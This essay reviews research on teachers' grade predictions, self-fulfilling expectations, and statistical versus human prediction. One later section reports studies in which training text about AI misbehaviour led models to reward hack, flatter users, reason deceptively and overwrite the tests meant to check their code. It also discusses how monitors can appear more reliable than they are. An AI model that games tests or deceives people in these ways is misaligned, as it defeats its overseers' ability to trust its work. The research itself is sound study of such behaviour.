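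There is good evidence that behaviour and general ability help explain why teachers judge some groups differently. Cornwell, Mustard and Van Parys (2013) found that American teachers rated girls above boys with the same test scores. Lee and Newton report that this gap almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how earlier teachers had rated the children's classroom behaviour. Maragkou cites similar work by Ferman and Fontes (2022), in which behaviour explained about two thirds of the gap against boys. But behaviour may not explain gaps between ethnic groups, and Burgess and Greaves argued that it could not explain the ones they found.

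In England, girls' stronger all-round records seem to be the main reason for their advantage in predicted grades. Maragkou and colleagues matched students on their earlier results as well as their A-level grades. According to the University of Cambridge, girls' advantage then fell by about 70% in subjects outside science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM), while boys had higher predictions in STEM subjects. Accounting for ambition and behaviour made little difference, but the behaviour measures were weak, consisting of recorded disabilities and primary school assessments.

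Maragkou also tested whether teachers were relying on the past results of girls and boys as groups. If they were, girls' advantage should be larger in classes where girls had usually done better than boys. But the results were similar whichever sex had done better.

Adjusting for behaviour has a further problem, because the ratings usually come from teachers. *Biased Behavior Assessments and the Gender Gap in School Grades* raises the possibility that teachers judge the same misbehaviour more leniently when the student is a girl. If so, a stereotype could affect the behaviour ratings as well as the grades, and adjusting for behaviour would hide its effect on the grades.

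Teachers respond to behaviour under both the halo and the information accounts, so showing that behaviour explains a gap would not settle the dispute, even if it were measured perfectly. The two accounts differ on whether teachers give behaviour the right weight. Suppose hard-working students get half a grade more in the exam than classmates of similar ability. A teacher who predicts half a grade more for them is using the information correctly, and will over-predict their grades by the same amount as everyone else's. A teacher who predicts a whole grade more will over-predict their grades by an extra half a grade, which is the halo. Errors in the exam average out, so they don't spoil this comparison.

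The 2018–19 records allow a rough version of the test. Teachers over-predicted much less for students with high GCSE scores. We would expect the opposite if teachers gave too much weight to a strong academic record, although the ceiling at A* makes the result hard to interpret. Among students with similar GCSE scores and the same A-level subjects, predictions were too high by 0.90 of a grade for girls and 0.75 for boys, so girls' records do not fully justify their higher predictions.

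The gap in over-prediction could reflect a halo effect or a stereotype, or boys may catch up late. Stratton and colleagues note that teachers described boys as more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, which is hard to factor into a grade. Predictions from several points in the year would help separate these explanations. If boys catch up late, the gap should shrink as the exam approaches and teachers see the extra work.

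Following teachers from class to class can also help separate stereotypes from responses to behaviour, because a teacher with a fixed stereotype should favour the same sex in every class, while the grading of a teacher responding to behaviour should vary with the students. *Gender differences in grading* (Contreras, 2024) compared teachers' grades with anonymously marked national exams and found a gap against boys, but teachers' grading behaviour did not persist across classes, which counts against a fixed stereotype. An experiment could go further by giving teachers identical work and separately varying the student's name and an irrelevant note about the student's conduct. If the name affected the grade, that would point to a stereotype, and if the note did, that would point to a halo effect.

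All of these tests depend on what teachers are asked to judge. If a predicted grade is meant to forecast an exam result, effort should count only as far as it improves that result. Dutch teachers, however, are expected to consider motivation and attitude when they recommend a secondary school, and a test score can't show whether they give those qualities too much weight. A better check would compare how pupils with equal test scores but different recommendations do in the same type of school.

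## Do assessors' expectations change the results they predict?

Teachers' expectations change students' results, but usually only a little. Even a small effect makes the results a less reliable check on the teachers' predictions.

A mistaken expectation can also change the marks without changing what the student learns. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) gives the example of a teacher who overestimates a student and marks their work more generously than identical work by a classmate. Jussim calls this bias, and reserves "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases where the student's achievement itself changes. Having somebody else mark the exam removes the teacher's bias but not the effect of a self-fulfilling prophecy. This may be why teachers' expectations predict the grades teachers award better than they predict standardised test scores.

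### Random names at Oak School

The best-known evidence comes from an elementary school in South San Francisco. Rosenthal and Jacobson misled its teachers about which pupils were promising and reported the results in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). *Unfinished Pygmalion* (Snow, 1969), a critical review of the book, describes the procedure.

In May 1964 the pupils took the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition", which supposedly identified children who were about to make an unusual spurt. It was really an IQ test that the teachers were unlikely to recognise. That autumn, each of the 18 teachers received a list of between one and nine "spurters" in their class. The researchers had chosen these children, about 20% of the pupils, at random. The pupils took the IQ test again in January 1965, May 1965 and May 1966, and the main results compare May 1964 with May 1965.

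Because the names were chosen at random, the teachers could not have learned anything real about the children from the lists. Any difference between the two groups had to come from chance or from giving the teachers the names.

| Grade | Pupils named | IQ gain, named pupils | IQ gain, other pupils | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
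| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

Rosenthal and Jacobson calculated that a difference as large as the overall one, 3.8 points, would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. Most of the difference came from 19 children in the first two grades. Nearly half of those children gained at least 20 points, compared with about a fifth of their classmates.

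On the reasoning part of the test, named girls in the first two grades gained about 40 points more than other girls, while named boys gained about 11 points less than other boys. Rosenthal and Jacobson also mention early results from a repeat of the experiment in two Midwestern schools, where naming had no effect on total IQ. On reasoning, the named boys benefited and the named girls fell behind, a reversal the researchers could not explain.

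### Impossible IQ scores

Robert Thorndike, an expert on testing at Columbia University, thought the data were worthless because some of the IQ scores were too low to be believable. Shanker Institute's *False Research vs Public Schools* (1971), a newspaper column hostile to the study, quotes his observation that one class had an average IQ of 31 and that the children entering first grade averaged 58.

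Snow, who worked on the review with Janet Elashoff, traced these averages to the reasoning scores from the first test. The test had no norms below an IQ of 60, so a child could score that low only by answering at random or getting questions systematically wrong. One child's reasoning IQ was 17 on the first test and then 148, 110 and 112 on the next three.

The named children were chosen at random, so a bad test does not by itself favour them. But in a group of only seven, one child who goes from 17 to 110 adds 13 points to the average gain. Jussim lists five named children with extreme changes, including that child and another who went from 133 to 202, and reports that the difference between the groups disappears without them. Removing large gains from only one group will shrink any difference, though, which weakens this objection. A fair reanalysis would apply the same limits to the other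 pupils' scores.

Teachers also gave the tests to their own classes, so they could have coached or encouraged the named children during the test. Snow adds that about a fifth of the pupils who took the first test dropped out of the study, and that the teachers could not remember the names on the lists and said they had barely looked at the lists. Large effects a year later are harder to believe if the teachers had forgotten the names, though the lists might still have shaped their first impressions.

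### When teachers already know their pupils

Later experiments support a small effect on IQ, and a larger one when teachers have just met their pupils. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments, including the original. On average, pupils whose teachers received falsely favourable information about them scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than the others, or just under 2 points on a typical IQ scale.

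The effect was much smaller when teachers had known the pupils for longer. In the four experiments where teachers had not yet taught the pupils, the mean effect was 0.32 standard deviations. It was 0.26 after one week of contact, 0.08 after two, and about zero in the eight experiments with longer contact.

Raudenbush's explanation for the null results is that teachers who already knew their pupils did not believe the researchers. In one experiment that began well into the school year, 61% of teachers later said that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement. If a false report does not change a teacher's expectations, the experiment cannot show what happens when expectations change. The null results are therefore better evidence that informed teachers are hard to mislead than that expectations have no effect.

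The same idea may explain why the effect varied unevenly with age. Among experiments with little prior contact, it averaged 0.31 in the first two grades, 0.04 in grades 3 to 6, and 0.25 in grade 7. Grade 7 was the start of junior high school, where teachers had heard less about the new pupils from colleagues. If the effect depended only on young children being easier to influence, it should not have returned at age 12 or 13.

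Raudenbush also tested whether coaching could explain the whole pattern. One 1972 experiment had found an effect only when the people giving the IQ test knew which children the researchers had named. But across the experiments with little prior contact, testers who did not know the names still found an effect, averaging 0.21. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns the two kinds of tester, as the 1972 study did, but it makes it unlikely that coaching explains the whole pattern.

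The larger figures should be treated with caution. Researchers who started early also tended to work harder at persuading teachers. In one school, the principal met teachers individually to stress the importance of the false IQ results. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, and when Raudenbush gave those experiments more weight, the combined result was no longer statistically significant.

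IQ may also be unusually hard for a teacher to change. Raudenbush cites a synthesis by Smith (1980), in which the average effect was 0.38 standard deviations on achievement but only 0.16 on IQ. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a chapter by Jussim, describes the remaining dispute over IQ as narrow, with critics putting the effect at zero and advocates putting it slightly above.

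### Expectations that teachers form themselves

Teachers normally form their expectations from students' past work, though experimenters can also give them false ones. To study the expectations teachers form themselves, researchers record them early in the year and test whether they predict achievement at the end, after adjusting for earlier test scores, background and motivation. *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk, 2018) cites a review by Jussim and Harber, which found that an expectation one standard deviation higher goes with achievement 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher among students who are similar on those measures.

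Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, conclude that teachers' expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. Jussim attributes two thirds to three quarters of the correlation between expectations and results to accuracy. For example, if expectations correlate at 0.6 with later achievement and the adjusted effect is 0.15, a quarter of the correlation looks self-fulfilling and the rest looks like accuracy.

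Even that quarter may be too high. The adjustment relies on earlier test scores, and errors in those scores can make a teacher's accurate predictions look like influence, just as they can make a fair teacher look biased. A teacher who knows every student's ability exactly will predict later results better than the earlier scores do, and that advantage will show up as influence in the adjusted analysis even if the teacher has none. Better measures of earlier achievement reduce the problem but may not remove it, because teachers may still know things about their students that researchers haven't measured.

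Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, followed 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms. Children tended to do better at the end of the year when their teachers expected more of them than their measured achievement, ability and motivation warranted. The effect may be concentrated in a few children. Timmermans and colleagues describe another study of first-graders, by Gentrup and Rjosk, in which expectations had no overall effect on the gap between girls and boys, but a subgroup of children whose teachers were strongly biased for or against them gained or lost ground accordingly.

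Teachers' expectations plausibly affect students' results by changing how teachers treat them. Timmermans and colleagues report that teachers give students they expect to do well more opportunities to learn, richer questions and more useful feedback. They also describe a meta-analysis by De Boer and colleagues of programmes designed to raise teachers' expectations, which improved achievement by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. But some of these programmes trained teachers to behave differently in class, which could help students whatever the teachers expected.

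### Two teachers and one student

*Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) separates the effect of teachers' expectations from teachers' ability to predict outcomes, without misleading anyone. It uses a national survey of American tenth-graders, who are about 16, in which two teachers each said how far they expected the same student to go in education. It then examines whether the student completed college.

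Suppose two students both have English teachers who expect them to finish college, but only the first student's maths teacher expects the same. If the first student is more likely to graduate, the maths teacher's confidence may have helped. But two favourable opinions are also better evidence of a promising student than one, so the comparison alone does not show whether that confidence had any effect.

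Papageorge and colleagues deal with this by treating each teacher's expectation as a measurement with an error in it. A simplified version shows the logic. Let each teacher's expectation be

$$T_1 = \theta + e_1, \qquad T_2 = \theta + e_2$$

where θ is the student's real prospects and the errors e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to θ and to each other. The two expectations then vary together only because both reflect θ, so their covariance equals the variance of θ. What is left of each teacher's variance is error. The error contains no information about the student, so if students do better when a teacher's error happens to be positive, the teacher must have influenced them.

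If results would otherwise rise one for one with θ, and each point of a teacher's error moves the result by k points, then

$$k = \frac{\text{cov}(T_1, \text{result}) - \text{cov}(T_1, T_2)}{\text{var}(T_1) - \text{cov}(T_1, T_2)}$$

Suppose each teacher's expectations have a variance of 100 and a covariance of 60 with the other teacher's. If expectations don't influence results, their covariance with results should also be 60. If it is 64, the extra 4 must come from the error variance of 40 (100 − 60), so k is 0.1.

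The estimate depends on the teachers' disagreements being errors. If the maths teacher has noticed a talent that the English teacher never sees, some of the disagreement is foresight, and k comes out too high. Mistakes that both teachers share make k too low, because the method counts them as part of the student's real prospects.

Papageorge and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.12, meaning that a 10% increase in a teacher's expectation raises a student's chance of completing college by about 1.2%, for example from 50% to 50.6%. The change is small for one student, but it comes from one teacher's opinion and lasts for years after the student leaves the class.

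### How influence flatters a prediction

Self-fulfilling predictions look more accurate than they are. Suppose a student's ability would earn a mark of 60, but the teacher predicts 70, and that expectation moves the result a tenth of the way toward the prediction, to 61. The prediction appears to be off by 9 marks, although the teacher misjudged the student's ability by 10.

If a is the mark the student would have got, p is the prediction and k is the share of the gap that closes, then

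$$\text{result} = a + k(p - a), \qquad \text{recorded error} = p - \text{result} = (1 - k)(p - a)$$

With k at 0.1, every recorded error is 10% too small, and the mean squared error is 19% too small. The predicted ranking also looks more accurate than it is. If predictions correlate at 0.60 with ability, and the two have the same variance, predictions will correlate at about 0.66 with results.

An adjustment of this size would make little difference to the A-level shortfall. If a tenth of the original gap had already closed, the 2.45-grade shortfall that UCAS found across three subjects would originally have been about 2.7 grades. The right adjustment may be even smaller, because teaching presumably follows what teachers really expect, not the higher grades that many of them knowingly send to universities.

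Even a small effect can change whether a teacher or a statistical model appears more accurate. In the same example, the teacher predicts 70 for a student who would have scored 60 without the teacher's influence. Suppose a model predicts 51 and nobody sees its prediction. Without that influence, the model would have been closer, with an error of 9 points against the teacher's 10. But the teacher's influence raises the score to 61, so the recorded errors are 10 points for the model and 9 for the teacher.

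The influence of teachers' expectations on results can also hide group bias. Jussim reports that some of the largest self-fulfilling effects occur among Black students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. Suppose a teacher underestimates two students by 10 marks each, and the low expectation then lowers one student's result by 1 mark and the other's by 3. The recorded errors are 9 and 7, so the prediction looks more accurate for the student who lost more marks because of the teacher's mistake.

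### Models that change what they predict

People who act on a statistical model's scores can produce the same effect, even though the model itself has no expectations of a student. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026) discusses systems that flag university students at risk of failing or dropping out. If a low score leads a university to give a student less support, the score can cause the failure it predicted. Dutta points out that measures of accuracy do not reveal this.

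Acting on a warning can also make a correct prediction look wrong. Georgia State University tracks more than 40,000 undergraduates against about 800 risk factors, and Dutta reports that students are in contact with an adviser within about 48 hours of a warning. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a student will get 50 without help, and the warning leads to tutoring that raises the result to 58. The recorded error is 8, so a university that looked only at accuracy might replace the model even though its warnings had helped students.

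Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of models that change the data they predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use, so the expected loss of a model with parameters φ is

$$\text{PR}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi)}\,[\ell(z; \phi)]$$

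Here D(φ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model, and ℓ is the model's loss on a case z. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining would not change it.

When predictions influence results only weakly, repeated retraining can lead to a stable model. In the earlier example, the model first predicts 70 and the student scores 61. If the retrained model predicts 61 for a similar student, that student scores 60.1, and the next prediction is even closer to 60. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss function is well behaved and the data do not shift too sharply as the model changes.

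A stable model may still be harmful. For example, a student might get 65 with extra lessons and 45 without them, at a school that offers lessons only to students with a predicted mark of at least 50. A model that predicts 65 and a model that predicts 45 would both be stable and exactly right, but the second would leave the student with 20 fewer marks. Comparing predictions with results cannot show which model is harmful.

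An experiment can test whether expectations change results. The school could hide the predictions for a random sample of students, give lessons to a random half of them, and compare the results. Hiding predictions also makes it fairer to compare a teacher with a model, although teachers' own expectations are much harder to hide from them.

For AI systems, the risk that a judgment will change the result it predicts depends on how developers use the judgment. A low score from an AI judge does not make a finished answer worse. Monitoring can change the outcome, because blocking an action on suspicion means nobody can see whether it would have done harm. In training, developers use the judgment to change the system deliberately.

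### Training text that expects AI to misbehave

Language models learn from text that includes predictions that AI systems will deceive people or seek power. A model might learn from these predictions how AI systems behave, and then behave that way itself. Researchers have tested this by changing the training text.

In an Anthropic study, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write two sets of documents. One set described Anthropic's Claude models as prone to reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than doing the task. The other described Claude as not doing this. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and they occasionally overwrote the tests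 meant to check their code. Further training like that given to commercial models removed the most severe behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about AI misbehaving made the models misbehave more in tests. Adding documents about AI behaving well cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

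These effects are much larger than the ones in classrooms, but the two are only loosely comparable. A teacher's expectation affects a student through how the teacher treats them, and the student may never learn what the teacher expected. Training text acts on the model directly, because training rewards the model for predicting that text. Nobody has to hold the expectation either, since a novelist who invents a treacherous AI contributes to the training data in much the same way as a researcher who predicts one.

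Another difference is that a teacher's expectation raises or lowers a student's existing level of achievement, whereas a language model has no behaviour before training, so its developer has to choose some text to train it on. The effect of that choice is easier to study than a teacher's influence, because a developer can train two copies of the same model on different documents and compare them.

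## When do statistical models predict better than people?

Statistical models usually predict at least as well as people when both have the same information and there are records of how similar cases turned out. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1920s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study in which Theodore Sarbin tested college counsellors against a formula at predicting new students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, notes from an earlier interview, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the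 formula's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of human judgment with statistical formulas in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" here means that a person weighs the evidence in their head. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula did at least as well as the person in every comparison.

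A much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than people. Grove and Meehl's summary of the same review covers 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy. They counted a clear win for either side if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Formulas won in 64 studies, people won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level.

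The review's rules for including studies favoured people. In most of the studies, the person had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had information that the person lacked. Experience and training made little difference, and the eight studies in which people predicted better had nothing obvious in common. But people and formulas did about equally well in nearly half the studies, so the review gives stronger support to the claim that formulas are rarely worse than to the claim that they are usually much better. Where accuracy is equal, cost may determine which to use. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision through a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

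### Why crude formulas do well

Even a crude formula can predict better than people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of combining the same facts. The figures below are the correlations between each method's predictions and the outcome.

| Outcome | Judges | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
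| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

To make a copy of a judge, researchers fit a formula to that judge's own predictions and then use the formula in the judge's place. The copy knows nothing about the real outcomes, yet in every row it predicts them better than the judge does. The usual explanation is that a formula applies the same weights each time, while a person's weights shift with mood, tiredness and whichever case came before. If a share c of the variation in a judge's predictions follows a consistent rule and the rest is noise, then

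$$r_{\text{judge}} = \sqrt{c} \times r_{\text{rule}}$$

For the Illinois judges, 0.33 divided by 0.50 is 0.66, and squaring that gives a c of about 0.44. On this rough estimate, more than half of the variation in their predictions was noise.

Consistency is only part of the explanation. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also tested formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each factor, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. These formulas predicted about as well as the copies. The judges' sense of how much each factor mattered had therefore added little beyond knowing whether it counted for or against a student.

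Exact weights matter less than one might expect because different weightings of the same factors mostly produce similar rankings. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. But the factors need a common scale. Dawes compares an applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. If the standard deviations are 100 and 0.4, the first applicant is 0.7 standard deviations ahead on the test but 1.0 behind on grades, so the second ranks higher with equal weights.

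Fitted weights need a lot of data to do better than equal weights. Dawes suggests 15 or 20 cases for each factor. Fitted weights clearly did best with 861 patients and 11 test scores, but equal weights did slightly better with 90 students and 10 measures.

Dawes knew of one published study in which models that copied people's judgments did not predict better than the people. In that 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and their copies were right 72% of the time. Lewis Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the new copies did better than the officers they came from. Predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right for 80% of the firms.

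People still have to decide which facts matter and turn them into something a formula can use. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the features did predict survival, so the doctors had identified useful information but combined it badly.

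Meehl's 1954 book also allowed for an exception. A formula might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, and so decisive that nobody needs to weigh them against other facts. Teachers sometimes have similar knowledge, for example that a student has been seriously ill since Easter. A feeling that a student lacks confidence is different, because such feelings are common and their effect on results is uncertain. The teacher has to decide how much weight to give them, and people are bad at this.

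### Predicting A levels from GCSEs

In *Grade expectations*, Wyness, Macmillan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the A-level results of 238,898 pupils who took the exams in 2008. Their models used each pupil's grades in 57 GCSE subjects and a total score, but no information from teachers.

One of their models, an ordered probit, gives each pupil a score s, a weighted sum of the GCSE results, and estimates a boundary τ at the top of each A-level grade. The chance of getting grade k or lower is

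$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - s)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose a pupil's score is 1.0, and the boundaries for a B and an A are 0.4 and 1.5. The pupil then has a 31% chance of an A, a 42% chance of a B and a 27% chance of something lower. The model predicts a B, and even if its probabilities are exactly right, that prediction will be wrong more often than not.

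The other method was a random forest, a form of machine learning. It builds 2,000 decision trees, each from a random sample of the pupils. Each tree sorts pupils by a series of splits, such as whether they got an A in maths. The program chooses each split using only 8 of the 58 available measures, picked at random, so that the trees aren't all alike. The forest then predicts the grade that the largest number of trees predict. Unlike the probit, it can detect grades that matter only in combination.

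The forest's extra flexibility did not improve accuracy. The probit correctly predicted the total for a pupil's best three A levels in 27% of cases, and the forest did so in 26%. *Predicting A-level grades accurately 'near-impossible task'* (Vinter, 2020), a university news release about an early version of the study, describes this as an improvement from one in five for teachers to one in four. The published paper gives a lower figure for teachers, 16%.

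However, the teachers and the models predicted results for different pupils. The 16% comes from Wyness's earlier study of university applicants from 2013 to 2015. The models' task was easier in one way, because the A* grade did not exist in 2008 and there were fewer possible grades. But the models also had to predict results for all A-level pupils, including weaker ones who never applied to university. The size of the models' advantage is therefore uncertain.

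Teachers' optimism probably explains much of the model's advantage. The probit's totals were too high for 44% of pupils and too low for 29%, a far more even split than in teachers' predictions. Lowering every total that teachers predicted by two points would close more than half of the gap. On single grades, where optimism builds up less, the model was right just under half the time, about the same as teachers in the earlier research that Wyness and colleagues review.

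Adding sex, ethnicity, family background and type of school did not improve the model, which still got 27% right, and adding test results from age 11 made almost no difference. Predictions were better for pupils with a GCSE in the same subject. Among pupils who achieved at least AAB, the share of correct totals rose from 55% to 62% for those who had taken related GCSEs. Teachers also see mock exams and recent coursework, and a model with access to those might do better than either teachers or the current model.

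The model under-predicted grades more often for some groups of high achievers than for others. Among pupils who achieved AAB or better, its predictions were at least two grades too low for 23% of those at non-selective state schools, compared with 11% at grammar and private schools. Within state schools, the model was 12 percentage points more likely to under-predict the grades of high achievers from poorer families than those of high achievers from richer ones. Wyness and colleagues suggest that these pupils' progress between 16 and 18 is harder to predict.

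If pupils at non-selective schools have lower GCSE grades on average, some such gap would appear even with a fair model, because comparing pupils who got the same results creates a false gap for models, as it does for teachers. The pattern reverses among pupils who finished below CCC, where the model over-predicted the grades of 77% of grammar school pupils and 65% of private school pupils, but only 56% of those at non-selective schools. A better test of fairness would compare pupils with the same *predicted* grades and check whether one group went on to do better. But even a fair model can harm a pupil who improves late, if the low prediction loses them an offer. Wyness told UCL that computer predictions should not replace those of teachers.

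### An essay written at age 11

Older formulas needed people to turn evidence into numbers, but language models can now do some of this conversion. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) used a study that has followed British children born in one week of 1958. At age 11, the children wrote about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used a language model to convert each essay into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability and errors. Wolfram then used machine learning to look for patterns linking these numbers to the children's test scores at age 11 and their education by age 33.

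Wolfram made the same predictions from two other sources. One was a set of 22 measures from the children's teachers, covering matters such as general knowledge, number work and behaviour. The other was a set of 33 genetic scores, each of which adds up many small genetic differences associated with a trait. The measure of success was R² on children whose data had not gone into the model:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the model}}{\text{squared error of predicting the average for everyone}}$$

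| Source | Cognitive ability at 11 | Education by 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' assessments | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Essay | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Genetic scores | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Teachers were the best single source for both outcomes, though not by much. An R² of 0.62 means that the squared error was 38% of what it would have been if every child had been given the same prediction. Combining all three sources reduced that to 30%. The order changed for some outcomes. The essay predicted reading scores at 16 slightly better than teachers did (0.58 against 0.56), but teachers predicted disruptive and aggressive behaviour much better (0.19 against 0.08).

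These results compare sources of information and do not show that teachers predict better than machines. The teachers filled in ratings but did not forecast test scores. A program worked out how much each rating should count, which is the help Dawes recommends. The teachers had also rated qualities close to the ones on the test, whereas the essay was about the child's imagined future. Simple linear formulas did about as well as more complicated methods with the teachers' ratings, but not with the essays, which gave the program far more numbers to use.

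Children born in 1958 may also differ from today's pupils. Wolfram calls the language technology arguably outdated by the time of publication. Newer models might extract more information from an essay, although switching to a later model's representation of the text changed little.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sarbin's students all went on to receive grades, whatever the counsellors had predicted. In many other settings, the human decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied this problem in New York, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Only released defendants can commit a crime or miss a court date, so a model can learn only from the defendants judges released.

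Suppose 50 of 100 young defendants have family in court. If released, 10% of that group would reoffend, compared with 50% of the others. The judge notices the families and releases only the first group. A model that has ages but no information about families will learn from those released that young defendants reoffend 10% of the time. If the court relies on that estimate and releases all 100, 30% will reoffend. The court could not have predicted this from the model's records, because they don't show how many of the jailed defendants would have reoffended if released.

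Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the 90 people the lenient judge released, let the model choose 10 of them to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so the researchers know what they did. They estimated that using the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates come from simulations, which assume that judges should care only about the outcomes the researchers measured.

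Selection can also make a good human judge look bad. Dawes's figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee covers only admitted students, and only 23 of them. A hypothetical committee's ratings and a formula's scores might each correlate at 0.40 with later success among all applicants, and at 0.50 with each other. If all three measures follow a bell curve and the committee admits its top-rated fifth of applicants, its ratings will correlate with success at only about 0.20 among those admitted, while the formula's correlation will fall only to about 0.29. The formula then seems better because admission has removed most of the differences between applicants that the committee could detect.

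AI developers face the same problem if human reviewers check only the outputs a monitor flags. Mistakes that the monitor misses never enter the records, so the monitor looks more reliable than it is. Reviewing a random sample of all outputs avoids this.

### When judgments stand in for outcomes

A model trained on people's judgments can predict outcomes better than those people can, as the copies of judges showed, but confirming this requires checking the predictions against real outcomes. Suppose teachers give confident students 3 marks more than their exam results justify. A model trained on the teachers' marks will learn to add those 3 marks. If the teachers' marks are also used as the test, this model will appear unbiased, and a model trained on exam results will appear to mark confident students 3 marks too low.

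Some of the older studies have a similar weakness. In the last row of Dawes's table, the outcome is professors' opinions of students they had taught, recorded as ratings. Dawes argues that these opinions are worth predicting whether or not they are right, because they largely determine a student's first job. But a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings does not show that the formula identifies the best psychologists.

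Using human judgments as the outcome can also make human predictors look more accurate than they are. In a 1941 study by Phyllis Wittman, psychiatrists predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and hospital staff later judged how well the treatment had worked. Grove and Meehl suspect that the predictions influenced those later judgments. Even so, Wittman's formula did much better than the psychiatrists. It identified 85% of the 139 patients who did not improve, while the psychiatrists identified 49%.

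Reward models carry the same risk when developers test them on more preferences from similar people. A reward model may well be more consistent than any one rater, but reproducing a bias the raters share will raise its accuracy score on such a test.

### Conditions that favour each side

A model has the advantage when its developer has many similar cases with known results and records of the relevant facts. The new cases need not match the old ones perfectly. Grove and Meehl point out that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it could lose half of that lead in a new hospital and still do better than the staff there. The staff may also have gained their experience elsewhere. A larger change, such as a new exam or a new kind of AI system, gives more reason to doubt the model.

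Equal weights are a reasonable choice when few results are known, and they can work when none are. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each point. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers weighted all the points equally. The chosen bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the existing bullet and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

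People have the advantage when they know a decisive fact that is missing from the data, or when nobody has worked out how to record what matters. Wolfram's results with children's essays suggest that language models are reducing the advantage people get from information that is hard to record, since nobody had to decide which features of the writing to measure. Language models do less about missing facts, because they can't use a fact, such as a broken leg, that nobody has written down.

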